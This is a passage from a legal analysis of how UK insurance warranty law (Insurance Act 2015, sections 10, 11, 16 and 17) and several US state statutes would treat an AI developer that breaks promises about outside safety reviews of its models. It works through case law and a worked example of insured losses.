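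Judges had tried to soften the rule by reading policies creatively, which made the results hard to predict. In *Kler Knitwear v Lombard*, a factory owner had its sprinklers inspected about 60 days late. The sprinklers worked, and a storm later damaged the factory. The policy labelled the inspection term a warranty and barred any claim after a breach "whether it increases the risk or not". The judge still held that the term had stopped cover only until the inspection took place. In *Sugar Hut v Great Lakes* (2010), a different judge enforced a nightclub owner's promise of a monitored burglar alarm literally. He held that the lack of one was enough to defeat a claim for fire damage, although it had not contributed to the loss.

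Some respondents defended the old rule. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers argued that a company that fails to inspect its sprinklers as promised is probably neglecting other precautions too, and that insurers should not have to cover it. The Commissions called this "rather aspirational", because people make mistakes and buy insurance partly for that reason. Their answer fits a forgotten inspection better than a developer's deliberate decision to drop a safeguard, but the rule they proposed treats both alike. Section 10 of the Act applies regardless of why the policyholder broke its promise.

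In 2007 the Commissions suggested a different rule: the insurer would pay if the policyholder proved that the breach had not contributed to the loss. Critics expected expensive investigations and disputes over proof. They also pointed out that some promises matter even when breaking them doesn't cause a particular accident. If a firm warrants that all its drivers will be over 21, the insurer should not have to cover a 20-year-old's crash just because the driver's age played no part in it.

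The Commissions therefore proposed suspending cover during a breach, and a separate rule about irrelevant breaches that became section 11. Of those who responded on suspension, 79% agreed. The Commissions also expected suspension to encourage policyholders to fix breaches, since they would know that doing so restored their cover. Under the old rule, a developer that had dropped its outside reviews could not regain its cover by bringing them back.

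### Section 10 step by step

Section 10(1), in Part 3 of the Act (*Warranties and other terms*), abolishes any rule of law that a breach of warranty discharges the insurer. Under section 10(2), the insurer instead has no liability for a loss that occurs, or is "attributable to something happening", after the breach and before it is remedied. Section 10(4) preserves the insurer's liability for what happens before the breach and, if the breach can be remedied, for what happens after the policyholder remedies it.

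The suspension starts automatically and affects only the insurer's liability. The contract continues, so the developer may have to keep paying premiums while it has no cover. The Law Commissions considered giving insurers a statutory right to cancel the policy after a breach but left this to the contract. The insurer may therefore be able to end the policy if it contains a cancellation clause.

Section 10(3) lists three situations in which a breach does not suspend cover, including a change of circumstances that makes the warranty inapplicable. A developer that had promised to keep guards at a data centre would be excused on this ground after closing the building. A developer that stopped outside reviews because of stronger competition probably would not, since competition makes a review more burdensome but not irrelevant.

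A breach is also excused if a later law makes it illegal to keep the promise. Parliament might, for example, forbid developers to give outsiders access to certain models. A law that merely allows a developer to revise its framework, as California's does, would not excuse the breach, because the developer could lawfully have kept the old version.

The insurer may also waive the breach, for example by telling the developer that cover will continue. Waiver was hard to explain under the old rule because the breach had already ended the insurer's liability, so there seemed to be no cover left to preserve. The Act removes this difficulty because a breach only suspends cover.

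### How a policyholder remedies a breach

For most warranties, the policyholder remedies a breach by ceasing to be in breach, and doesn't have to undo what it did. The Law Commissions give the example of a ship whose owner has promised not to sail it through a certain strait. If the ship goes through anyway and comes out safely, the owner is no longer in breach and the cover resumes.

This test does not work for a promise with a deadline, because a policyholder who has missed the deadline can never meet it. Section 10(5) therefore treats the breach as remedied once the risk that the warranty addresses is again "essentially the same as that originally contemplated by the parties". If a firm promises to have its fire alarm inspected every 30 days but has it inspected on day 40, it has no cover for ten days. Cover then resumes because the insurer is again insuring a building with a recently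 inspected alarm, as it agreed to do.

The Commissions think *De Hahn* would be decided differently today. Although the ship could not go back and leave Liverpool again with a full crew, the insurer faced the risk it had accepted once the six men came aboard, so it would have to pay for the later loss. In a paper on the draft clauses, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2014) applied the same reasoning to a yacht owner who pays a premium on 15 June instead of 1 June. If a storm damages the yacht on 1 July, the insurer cannot refuse the claim just because the payment was late.

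The Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) describe the deadline rule more loosely than the Act does. According to the Notes, a policyholder that misses a deadline remedies the breach by complying later. The two tests give the same answer in the alarm and yacht examples, but they can differ in other cases because late compliance does not always restore the original risk.

The Law Commissions illustrate this with a policyholder who promises to store bottles of fine wine on their sides in a cool cellar within a month of receiving them, but leaves them upright in a warm room for four months. By the time the bottles reach the cellar, the corks have dried out and the wine is more likely to spoil. The policyholder is now storing the wine as promised, but the insurer never agreed to cover wine with damaged corks, so the breach continues. The wording of the Act supports this stricter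 view. In *Scotbeef*, the Court of Appeal considered the relevant sections clear enough to apply without the Notes.

Some breaches cannot be remedied. If the policyholder promised to keep information confidential and then disclosed it, the information cannot become secret again, so the suspension of cover lasts indefinitely.

### When an untested model is already in use

The developer in the worked example made two promises, and each has its own test. The promise to keep version 4 of the framework in force has no deadline, so the developer remedies that breach by restoring the review commitment on 1 August, provided the restored text is version 4 again. If the developer had instead put the commitment into a new version 6 that differed in other ways, the insurer could argue that the breach was continuing, because the 2015 Act kept the older rule of exact compliance.

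The deadline for the promise to have every model tested "before release" is the day of release. The developer missed it for Model A on 1 May. When it readopts the commitment in August, it undertakes to have Model B tested, but the public is still using an untested Model A, so the risk is not yet the one the insurer agreed to cover.

The Scottish case *Murray v Scottish Automobile* (1929) supports this. The owner had insured a car for private use but hired it out on most days, and it was destroyed while in a garage overnight. The court refused the claim because the overnight parking was part of the hire business. The Law Commissions would reach the same result under section 10 because the owner would remain in breach until the hiring stopped or at least became less important than private use. A developer that republishes its review commitment while still selling the untested model is in a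 similar position.

Even a late test might not be enough, because the reviewer may find that Model A is very good at helping intruders, and testing alone does not make it less dangerous. The Commissions suggest asking why the warranty was in the policy and whether the later steps achieve that purpose in substance. An insurer wants a review before release so that the developer can find and deal with serious faults before anyone is harmed. The developer would therefore probably have to repair the faults or withdraw the model. In the example, it has tested and repaired Model A by 15 August. Cover is suspended from 1 April to 15 August, so a loss on 10 August would not be covered, even though the review commitment was back in force by then.

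The problem would be harder if someone had stolen a copy of Model A's weights in June, because the thief would still have the old version after the developer repaired its own in August. The Commissions' wine example suggests that the result depends on how the policy words the promise.

If the promise has a deadline, as "before release" does, the developer must restore essentially the original risk. That may be impossible if a thief has an unrepaired copy, as it was with the damaged corks. Under section 10 alone, the insurer would then owe nothing for any loss during the rest of the year, including harm from the properly reviewed Model B. The developer could argue that a single stolen copy leaves the overall risk "essentially" unchanged. The Act does not define "essentially", and the answer might depend on how dangerous the copy was.

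The policy could instead contain a continuing promise that "the insured will not offer any model that an outside reviewer has not tested". The developer would stop being in breach once the test was done, and its cover would resume. The insurer would still not cover harm done with the stolen copy if it was attributable to the theft in June. The Commissions reach the same result for wine when the storage warranty has no deadline. Moving the bottles to the cellar remedies the breach, but the insurer does not pay for wine that spoils later because of the dried corks.

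A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, just as the policyholder who disclosed a secret could not take it back. If the developer had warranted that it would carry out a review before release and did not do so, it might have no way to remedy the breach.

### Linking a later loss to the period of breach

In loss 4, the intrusion happened in June, but the harm occurred on 1 October, after the developer had remedied its breach. Baris Soyer, a professor of insurance law, gave the Law Commissions a comparable example. A ship enters a war zone in breach of warranty, damages its propellers there and sinks after it has left. The breach is over by then, but the insurer does not pay because the loss is attributable to something that happened during the breach.

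Section 10(2) excludes a loss that occurs after the breach is remedied if the loss is attributable to something that happened during the breach, even though section 10(4), read alone, seems to preserve the insurer's liability for it. Section 10(2) separately excludes every loss that occurs during the breach, so the words "attributable to something happening" can matter only if the loss comes later. The Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* confirm that Parliament included those words for this situation.

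The Act does not explain how close the connection has to be. This matters for AI because harm can follow a long series of events. For example, a developer trains and releases a model, someone uses it to break into a computer system, and the victim suffers harm, perhaps months later. If Model A finished training in February, then in loss 4 the training came before the breach, the release and intrusion came during it, and the harm came after the breach was remedied.

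The intrusion is the clearest link between the breach and the loss. It led directly to the harm, as the propeller damage did in Soyer's example, and happened while an untested model was on the market.

The early release is more weakly connected to the loss. In the Commissions' example, the ship saves two days by passing through the forbidden strait, then meets an unexpected storm that it would have missed on the permitted route. The insurer has to pay, even though the damage would not have happened without the breach, because the ship presented the same risk as before once it had left the strait. Similarly, if someone misused the tested and repaired Model A in September, the insurer could not escape liability merely by pointing to its early release. But if the September attacker used an unrepaired copy stolen in June, the insurer could rely on the theft.

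Section 10(4) preserves the insurer's liability for losses attributable to something that happened before the breach. The developer might argue that the loss is attributable to the February training, since without it there would have been no Model A. This argument is probably too broad, because it would make the insurer cover almost any harm from a model trained before the breach, however dangerous the developer's later conduct.

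Training would matter more if the warranty were about training. Suppose the developer had promised to filter instructions for making weapons out of its training data, but failed to do so for a model it trained in June. It restores the filter for later models in August, but the June model helps someone cause harm in October. The insurer could trace that loss to the training, because the model has had the fault since June, like the damage to the corks.

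The same provision can help a developer when an incident starts before the breach of warranty. Suppose an intruder uses an older, properly reviewed model to enter a hospital's network on 25 March, and the hospital suffers its loss on 20 April. The loss occurs during the breach, but it is attributable to the intrusion, which happened before the breach began on 1 April, so section 10(4) appears to preserve the cover.

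### When the term is also a condition precedent

Section 10 can still apply if an insurer calls the promise a condition precedent in the hope of a stricter result. In *Scotbeef*, the warehouse firm's promises were both warranties and conditions precedent, and the Court of Appeal applied section 10(2) to them.

The firm never corrected its contract with the meat producer, so the court did not have to decide whether doing so would have restored cover. The firm's policy let the insurer reject a claim after a breach of a condition precedent. An insurer with similar wording might argue that it can reject a claim even after the policyholder has remedied the breach. That would leave the policyholder worse off than under section 10, so the wording would have to satisfy the Act's rules on contracting out.

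Section 10 does not apply to a condition precedent that is not a warranty. The effect of such a condition depends mainly on the policy's wording, though section 11 may limit it. Suppose the policy makes payment of a claim conditional on the developer sending the outside reviewer's report within thirty days, and the report arrives on day 40. The policyholder with the late alarm inspection gets its cover back on day 40 because its promise was a warranty, but the developer cannot use that rule to get its claim paid. If the condition applies only to individual claims, the developer's cover for other claims is unaffected.

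The reform may also change how judges classify unclear terms. Before the Act, they sometimes avoided calling a term a warranty to save the policyholder's cover. Under the Act, calling it a warranty can help the policyholder, because section 10 then gives the policyholder a chance to remedy the breach. The Law Commissions therefore expected courts to start classifying harsh but ambiguous terms as warranties. An insurer that wants its liability to end permanently would have to say so clearly.

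### The worked example under section 10

The table compares what the insurer would pay under section 10 alone, under the old rule of discharge, and under avoidance.

| Loss | Amount | Section 10 alone | Old discharge rule | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 15 March, before the breach | $20m | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| 2: 10 June, billing system | $50m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3: 20 June, misuse of Model A | $80m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
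| 4: 1 October, from the June intrusion | $40m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5: 1 November, Model B | $10m | $10m | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$200m** | **$30m** | **$20m** | **$0** |

Under section 10, the insurer pays for loss 1, which came before the breach, and loss 5, which came after the remedy and was unconnected with the breach period. Under the old rule, the breach on 1 April would have ended its liability for all later losses, so it would have paid only for loss 1. The difference is just $10m because the other losses either occurred during the breach or, in the case of loss 4, resulted from an event in that period.

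Even before the Act, an insurer could not avoid a policy (cancel it from the start) merely because the policyholder broke a warranty later in the year. In *The Good Luck*, Lord Goff explained that a breach of warranty discharged the insurer from liability as of the date of the breach. To avoid the policy, the insurer needed a separate ground, such as false information the developer gave before the policy began.

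Section 10 suspends cover even for losses that have nothing to do with the broken promise. In Loss 2, the developer therefore gets nothing for the $50m breach of its billing system, although an outside review of Model A could not have prevented it. The link between the broken promise and the loss becomes relevant under section 11.

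## When must a UK insurer pay because the breach was irrelevant to the loss?

Where section 11 of the 2015 Act applies, an insurer cannot rely on a broken promise to refuse a claim if breaking the promise could not have made the loss more likely. The section can therefore restore cover for a loss such as the billing breach, which an outside review could not have prevented.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted to stop insurers from escaping liability through terms that plainly had nothing to do with the loss. They thought an insurer might do this when it suspected fraud but did not want to prove it. The Bill that went to Parliament in July 2014 left out their first draft of a clause to prevent this. According to Michelmores' *Insurance Bill update*, including it would have kept the Bill off the fast track for uncontroversial reforms, because of fears that it would cause uncertainty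 and might catch terms that define the risk as a whole. The revised draft exempted such terms without defining them, and lawyers still disagree about which terms they are.

### The tests in order

Gürses (2018), in *Risk definition in insurance law*, applies the section to a yacht whose owner has warranted that it will be "fully crewed at all times". The master leaves, and a fire damages the yacht during the two months the owner takes to find another. The insurer must first prove that the owner broke the promise, which is easy here.

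The court then asks whether the term defines the risk as a whole. If it does, section 11 does not apply, and the court decides the claim under section 10 or the policy's own wording. The Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a term that bans commercial use of a property or vehicle.

If the term is narrower than that, the court applies an objective test of whether complying with it would usually reduce the chance of a certain type of loss, or of loss in a certain place or at a certain time. For example, a burglar alarm makes theft less likely, and a night watchman makes loss less likely at one site during certain hours.

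Finally, the policyholder must show that its failure to comply could not have increased the risk of the actual loss "in the circumstances in which it occurred". In the Notes' example, a policyholder that fitted the wrong window lock can still claim for a flood. The yacht owner has a harder task, because a master might have prevented the fire or put it out sooner. If the owner fails this test, the suspension of cover applies to the fire and the insurer pays nothing.

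Section 11 covers warranties and, according to the Notes, may also cover conditions precedent and exclusions. Suppose a policy excludes "loss arising from any model that no outside reviewer tested", and the reviewer would have tested only for dangerous abilities. If an untested model reproduces a copyrighted song, the developer could argue that the missing test had no bearing on the claim. The insurer would reply that an exclusion does not require the developer to do anything, so there is nothing to comply with.

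Section 11 does not help a policyholder that breaks a term too remote from any loss. The Commissions mention the duty to pay the premium, which does not make any accident less likely. This result is odd, because breaking such a term is plainly irrelevant to the loss. A developer that had promised to tell its insurer about every framework change within seven days might have this problem. It would have to argue that prompt notice does reduce some kind of loss, perhaps because the insurer can object before the next release.

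### Between causation and fairness

The Commissions illustrated the last test with a car that has a broken headlight, although its owner has warranted that it is roadworthy. If the car skids on black ice in the dark, the insurer does not have to pay, because the broken headlight could have contributed to the accident even though it did not cause it. If the car hits a truck in daylight, the insurer pays, because the headlight could not have mattered.

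This makes section 11 harder for policyholders to satisfy than an ordinary causation test. Suppose the developer could prove that an outside reviewer would have missed the fault behind loss 3, the $80m misuse of Model A. That evidence might win the case under New Zealand's statute, which requires the policyholder to show that the breach did not cause or contribute to the loss. It probably would not be enough under section 11, because a review could have found the fault.

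Section 11 is not a general test of fairness, so the court does not weigh how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, or how badly the policyholder needs the money. Nor can it order the insurer to pay part of a loss as a compromise. A developer that dropped its outside reviews to save money can recover for the billing breach on the same terms as one whose reviewer fell ill.

Academics disagree about how far the wording avoids causation. In *Insurance Contracts after the Insurance Act 2015*, Merkin and Gürses argue that a court must examine why the loss happened, because the Act refers to the circumstances in which it occurred. Song, in *Causation or correlation* (2023), agrees that the wording mixes two inquiries. "Could have increased the risk" concerns the general odds of a loss, viewed from the time of the insurance, while "the circumstances in which it occurred" concerns a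 particular past event. For example, the driver on the icy road could argue that the ice would have been invisible even with both headlights working, and the court would then have to investigate the accident itself.

Song proposes a middle course called general causation. An insurer could refuse a claim only if the breach was of a kind that tends to cause such losses, but nobody would need to prove that it caused this one. A statistical link would not be enough. For instance, buildings without burglar alarms may have more fires because their owners tend to be less careful about fire too, but Song would not let an insurer refuse a fire claim on that basis.

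The distinction could decide whether the insurer must pay for loss 2. The insurer might produce figures showing that companies that cut safety reviews also suffer more data breaches. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers argued similarly that a firm that neglects its sprinklers probably neglects other precautions. A court that followed Song's reading would exclude the figures, but one that looked only at general odds might consider them.

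### The missing certificate in *MOK v Argo*

Mrs Justice Dias (2024) gave the first judgment to consider section 11, nine years after the Act, in *MOK v Argo*. MOK, a Dubai oil trader, had insured a cargo of petrol blended with methanol for $7.5m and shipped it from Oman to Yemen. About nine tonnes of water got into the cargo during loading, and the Yemeni authorities refused it entry.

The policy's survey warranty required an "inspection/certification" of the cleanliness of the ship's tanks and of the pipelines connecting them to the tanks on shore. At the loading port, an inspector opened the drain valves at the pipelines' lowest point to look for residues, then tapped the pipes and listened for a hollow sound. The surveyors also asked the terminal what the pipes had carried before. The judge accepted this as a sufficient inspection, but nobody certified the pipelines until March 2023,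 almost six years later and long after the litigation had begun.

MOK argued that a missing certificate could not have let water into the cargo. The judge agreed that the inspection was the critical part of the warranty and that a certificate served only as evidence. But the parties had required both, and she held that the insurers could rely on the breach, however technical it was.

She then held that a court applying section 11 must ask how complying with "the entire term" would affect the risk, rather than what the particular breach led to. Inspecting and certifying the tanks and pipelines could reduce the risk of water contamination, so failing to comply with the warranty could have increased it. It made no difference that MOK had carried out the part of the warranty that would have kept water out.

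These remarks are obiter, meaning they were not needed for the decision and do not bind later courts. MOK had already lost because the cargo had never met its specification, with or without the water. The judge said she would deal with the warranty only briefly. She also found it unclear whether the loss came before or after the breach, because there was no evidence of how soon a certificate was due. If the loss came first, section 11 would not have mattered.

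The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out a tension between the judgment and a paragraph of the Explanatory Notes that the judgment does not quote. Under that paragraph, the insurer should have to pay unless the breach "could potentially have had some bearing" on the likelihood of the actual loss. The judge relied on a different paragraph, under which no direct causal link is needed. The two paragraphs are compatible, because a breach can have some bearing on a risk without causing the loss. But it is hard to see what bearing the missing certificate had.

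The wording of section 11 partly supports each side. Its opening test concerns "compliance" with the term, which fits the judge's approach. Its final test concerns "the non-compliance with the term" and the circumstances of the loss, which suggests that the court should look at what the policyholder actually failed to do. On that reading, the court would use the whole term to decide whether section 11 applies, and the particular breach to decide whether the policyholder benefits from it. This would fit the purpose of the reform better. Song's general causation also supports this reading, since a missing certificate does not tend to cause water damage to cargo. For now, though, the only English judicial guidance favours the insurer.

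### Terms that define the risk as a whole

In *Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation Limited v Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd* (2025), the Singapore High Court made the first reported attempt to explain the exception for terms that define the risk as a whole. An offshore rig, the Teras Lyza, capsized in June 2018 while a tug was towing it from Vietnam to Taiwan. The bank that held the mortgage claimed $70m under a policy governed by English law. The insurers alleged breaches of several warranties, including promises to comply with statutory requirements, to follow standard operational procedures for every move, and to carry out a named surveyor's recommendations.

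Each side called an English barrister as an expert. The insurers' expert, Mr Berry KC, said that a term defines the risk as a whole if it would affect the insurer's overall assessment of the risk, for example when setting the premium. He thought section 11 deals only with utterly irrelevant breaches, such as a failure to install sprinklers in a factory that a typhoon later destroys.

Guy Blackwood KC, who represented the bank and had also argued MOK's case, said that a term must be fundamental enough to define the scope of the insurance. His examples were limits on geography and use. Towing the rig to a different destination, or stopping on the way to drill, would change what the insurers had agreed to cover.

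The judge, Kwek Mean Luck, leaned towards Blackwood's view. He found it closer to the Law Commissions' examples and to the abuse they wanted to end, and said that the warranties in the policy did not appear fundamental enough to define the risk as a whole. Berry's test also fits his own example poorly, because an insurer surely considers working sprinklers when it prices a factory. A promise to install them would therefore affect its overall assessment and might fall outside section 11.

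However, Berry's view has some support in the same Law Commission report. Besides the private car that its owner hired out, the Commissions gave the example of a requirement about a ship's class, the rating that inspectors give a ship for its construction and upkeep. A ship's class does not limit where the ship goes or what it carries, but the Commissions put the requirement outside section 11 because it affects "the insurer's overall assessment of the risk", which is almost exactly Berry's test.

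The judge's remarks carry limited weight. They were obiter, because he found no breach of any warranty, and a Singapore ruling does not bind an English court. The insurers also won on appeal in March 2026. Giving the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd and others v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp*, Justice Steven Chong (2026) found that the bank had failed to prove that a peril of the sea caused the capsize, or that recovering and repairing the rig would have cost more than its insured value. The appeal judges agreed that no warranty had been breached, but expressly declined to comment on the meaning of "risk as a whole".

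No English decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled either dispute. Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK EMEA Case Law Snapshot 2025* (2026) reports two Court of Appeal rulings on the Act from 2025. *Scotbeef* was decided on how the terms were classified and on section 10, and *Delos Shipping v Allianz* concerned what a company counts as knowing when it presents a risk to its insurer. In July 2026 the High Court let an insurer avoid a shipping policy in *Cometsambre v Lloyd's Insurance Company*. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) explains that the policyholder had failed to disclose material facts, which is covered by a different part of the Act.

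### A whole framework, a single test and a pause

A promise to follow an entire safety framework resembles the rig owner's promise to follow standard operational procedures, which the Singapore judge thought did not define the risk as a whole. The developer could add that a framework governs how it builds and releases models but does not change what business it is in. The insurer's best answer is probably that a framework, like a ship's class, sets a general standard of care, and that an insurer might well base its premium on it. The developer's argument seems stronger, but it rests largely on one foreign judge's passing remarks.

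Even if the developer wins that argument, it could still fail the last test under the whole-term reading. A framework may include rules to keep intruders out of the company's computer systems and so prevent theft of its models. Suppose the developer follows all those rules and drops only the outside review, and an intruder then breaks into the billing system. Following the framework as a whole would tend to reduce the risk of such a break-in. On the reasoning in *MOK*, the insurer could therefore refuse the $50m claim, even though the developer never relaxed its computer security.

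An insurer that bundles many safeguards into one clause thus gains in two ways. The more subjects the clause covers, the more it looks like a definition of the whole risk. Even if it isn't one, some part of the clause would tend to reduce the risk of almost any kind of loss. A developer that breaks one commitment out of twenty could be in the same position as if it had broken all of them.

In reply, the developer could point out that the inspection and the certificate in *MOK* concerned the same pipes and the same danger, so a court could confine the reasoning to closely connected duties. It could also rely on *Scotbeef*, where the Court of Appeal classified the sub-clauses under one heading separately, which suggests that a single clause can contain several terms. It would be safer to settle the matter in the policy by putting each safeguard in its own numbered clause and stating that each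 is a separate term for the purposes of section 11.

A promise to carry out one named test is easier to deal with. If an outside reviewer must test every model's ability to help hackers, the promise is plainly meant to prevent one kind of loss, and a developer that skipped the test could still recover if a model defamed someone. But even a short clause can have several parts. Suppose it requires the reviewer to test each model and sign a report, and the reviewer tests Model A thoroughly but never signs. If someone then uses Model A to break into a hospital's network, the developer is in MOK's position, with a proper inspection but no certificate.

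The words "every model" raise a similar problem. If Model B had been on sale in July after a proper review, while Model A remained untested, someone might have caused a loss by misusing Model B during the suspension. The missing review of Model A could not have made Model B more dangerous, so the developer should recover if the court looks at the particular breach. But on the whole-term reading, the insurer could argue that testing every model reduces misuse in general.

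A commitment to pause is the most likely of the three to define the risk as a whole. Suppose the developer promises not to train or release any model above a certain level of ability until specified safeguards are in place. This looks like a limit on use, and a developer that goes ahead anyway is a little like the rig owner who stops to drill. If a court agreed, breaking the promise would suspend cover for every kind of loss, including the billing breach, and section 11 could not restore it. The developer would argue that a pause is a temporary precaution against one kind of loss, the catastrophic misuse of a very capable model.

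The drafting could decide whether a court treats a term as a description of the insured activity or as a precaution. "This policy covers the development of models below level X" describes the activity, while "The insured will delay training until security standard Y is in place" reads more like a precaution. If a court treated the delay as a precaution, the developer could recover for harm from an older model that the delay would not have affected, but probably not for harm from the model whose training it should have delayed.

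### The worked example with section 11

The developer in the example warranted that it would keep version 4 of its framework in force and have an outside reviewer test every model. Assume that version 4 covers only testing and releasing models, not the company's other computer systems. If the warranty does not define the risk as a whole, the developer can show that breaking the warranty could not have increased the risk of the billing breach, and the insurer must pay loss 2.

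| Loss | Amount | Section 10 alone | Sections 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 15 March, before the breach | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| 2: 10 June, billing system | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| 3: 20 June, misuse of Model A | $80m | $0 | $0 |
| 4: 1 October, from the June intrusion | $40m | $0 | $0 |
| 5: 1 November, Model B | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| **Total** | **$200m** | **$30m** | **$80m** |

Section 11 does not help the developer with losses 3 and 4, because both involved Model A while it was on the market without a review, and a review might have led the developer to repair it before anyone misused it. If the warranty does define the risk as a whole, the total stays at $30m. The total also stays at $30m if version 4 contains rules on computer security and the court follows *MOK*, even if the developer complied with those rules throughout.

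### Contracting out under sections 16 and 17

An insurer that wants to avoid these results can ask the developer to accept harsher terms. CPB Law's February 2026 commentary, *Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd v Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd*, advises insurers to consider contracting out of section 11 where they need certainty. Sections 16 and 17 of the Act allow this in business insurance, within limits.

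Section 9 bans turning a representation into a warranty, and section 16 makes any attempt to get round that ban ineffective. The parties can replace the rules in sections 10 and 11 with a harsher term, but only if it meets the transparency requirements in section 17.

The two requirements are that the insurer must take sufficient steps to draw the term to the policyholder's attention before they make the contract, and that the term must be clear and unambiguous about its effect. In judging both, a court considers the kind of policyholder and the circumstances of the deal. An insurer may therefore need to explain much more to a small warehouse firm than to an AI company with a legal department. If the policyholder or its agent actually knew about the term when the contract was made, the policyholder cannot complain that the insurer failed to point it out.

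In *MOK*, a policy's warning about breach of warranty failed to contract out of the Act. The policy said that a failure to comply with a warranty "will, in normal circumstances, void this insurance policy". Unusually, it was the policyholder, MOK, that argued this wording contracted out. It said the parties had replaced section 10 with a rule that a breach made the policy void, and that the insurers had lost the right to rely on that rule by defending the case as if the policy were still in force.

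Mrs Justice Dias held that the sentence had no contractual effect, so section 10 still applied. It read like a warning, and it appeared in the cover note but not in the certificate of insurance. The policy used the same words about conditions precedent, where they only described what would happen anyway. Nobody could say with confidence which circumstances were "normal", or what would follow from a breach in abnormal ones. She was unsure whether section 17 applies when the policyholder relies on the term, but if it did, the sentence was too ambiguous to meet its requirements.

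To restore the old rule for an AI developer, an insurer would have to be much more explicit. It could write that a breach of the outside-review warranty permanently ends its liability for all later losses, even if the developer remedies the breach and the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss. If that wording satisfied section 17, the insurer in the worked example would pay only for loss 1, a total of $20m. A clause that excluded only section 11 would leave the total at $30m.

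Frontier developers would probably buy such policies through specialist brokers, who usually act as the policyholder's agents. If the broker knew about a clause, the developer cannot argue that the insurer should have pointed it out. The developer might still be able to argue this if the insurer added the clause to a long renewal document at the last minute and the broker missed it.

A well-advised developer can still argue that the wording is ambiguous, because knowing about a term does not make it clear. It might say that "cover ceases on breach" leaves unclear whether cover ends permanently or only until the developer remedies the breach. It could also argue that the clause replaces section 10 but not section 11. The insurer's liability would then end on 1 April, but the developer could still use section 11 to claim losses 2 and 5, because the breach had nothing to do with the billing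 system or the properly reviewed Model B. That would bring the total back to $80m, although the insurer could use the whole-term reading to contest loss 5.

An insurer might try a less obvious route and include a clause in which the parties agree that the safety framework "defines the risk as a whole". The developer could reply that the Act leaves that question to the court, so the parties' agreement doesn't settle it. If the framework would otherwise fall within section 11, the clause puts the developer in a worse position than the Act does, so it too must satisfy section 17. If the clause doesn't state what the developer would lose, it might not be clear enough, even for a company with expert brokers.

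## How do the rules differ between US states?

The United States has no national equivalent of the 2015 Act. State law governs insurance contracts, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left most regulation of insurers to the states too. Federal judges therefore apply state rules when they hear insurance disputes. If a developer drops its outside reviews, whether it loses most of its cover could depend on which state's law applies.

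States differ mainly in what the insurer must show. In some, a breach is enough if the policy's wording is strict. In others, the insurer must show that the broken promise was material (important to the risk), that the breach raised the risk of loss, or that it helped cause the loss.

| State and provision | What defeats cover | Policies covered | Who must prove it | Must the breach still exist at the time of loss? |
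|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Insurance Code 440–449 | Breach of a material promise, or of any promise if the policy declares that breaking it avoids cover | Policies generally | In the leading case, the policyholder had to prove that it had complied | No |
| New York, Insurance Law 3106 | A breach that materially increases the risk | Policies generally, except for marine warranties | Insurer | Not stated |
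| Wisconsin, section 631.11(3) | A breach that increases the risk at the time of loss or contributes to the loss | Policies generally, with some exceptions | Insurer | Yes |
| Nebraska, section 44-358 | A breach that contributes to the loss | Any insurance policy | Insurer | Yes |
| Texas, Insurance Code 862.054 | A breach that contributes to the destruction of the property | Fire insurance on personal property | Not stated | Not stated |

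### California and the importance of the promise

California's rules are the closest of the five to the old English law. They date from 1935, and California Legislative Information's *California Insurance Code* still had them in their original form in July 2026. If one side violates a material warranty, the other can rescind the policy. Breaking an immaterial term does not allow rescission unless the policy states that it does. Under section 449, a breach without fraud "merely exonerates an insurer from the time that it occurs", which amounts to discharge.

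Rescission and discharge are hard to reconcile, since rescission normally undoes a contract from the start. If a developer openly drops a commitment in April, section 449 seems to fit better, so the insurer would still have to pay for a loss in March. Nothing in these sections reinstates the cover if the developer later restores the commitment.

Under section 445 of California's Insurance Code, if a policy states that someone intends to do something that materially affects the risk, the statement is a warranty that they will do it. If a California policy listed the non-binding goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap as things the company intended to do, the insurer could argue that they had become warranties.

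Section 443 helps the developer by requiring any express warranty made by the time the policy is executed to appear in the policy, or in another document that the policyholder has signed and the policy refers to. A framework on a company's website is usually unsigned, so an insurer that wants to rely on commitments in it would do better to copy them into the policy.

The leading case on what makes a promise material is the California Supreme Court's *Holz Rubber Co., Inc. v. American Star Ins. Co.* (1975). Holz, a manufacturer in Lodi, had insured its stock against fire with two insurers. It paid about a fifth or a sixth of the rate for buildings without sprinklers, and the policies required it to use due diligence to "maintain" its sprinkler system in working order. Holz built a new warehouse and started storing stock there before installing the sprinklers. The warehouse burned down in February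 1968, destroying stock worth about $122,000, while the sprinkler equipment lay outside, ready to install.

Holz argued that the sprinkler clause affected only the premium. The judges disagreed and held that it was a material warranty, because sprinklers reduce fire losses and the insurers had considered them when setting the price and amount of cover. Holz still won, because the judges read "maintain" as referring to the sprinklers that existed when the policy began. The clause did not deal with new buildings, although other parts of the policy allowed Holz to construct them. Holz therefore only had to use due diligence in getting the new sprinklers installed, and the jury had found that it did.

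AI developers release new models much as Holz put up new buildings, so if a policy required a developer to "maintain its existing programme of outside reviews", a California court might let the developer release a new model while still arranging its review. The developer in the worked example could not argue this, because it promised to have every model tested before release.

A similar argument failed in the California Court of Appeal in *American Way Cellular, Inc. v. Travelers Property Casualty Co* (2013). A broker's application for the company stated that its premises had sprinklers, though they had never had any. After a fire in 2008, the company argued that it could not "maintain" something that did not exist. The court held that working sprinklers were a condition precedent to cover, and the company recovered nothing and had to return a $250,000 advance. The court had found no California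 ruling on a similar clause, so it followed decisions from Massachusetts, New Jersey and several federal courts that had enforced promises about alarms, smoke detectors and sprinklers.

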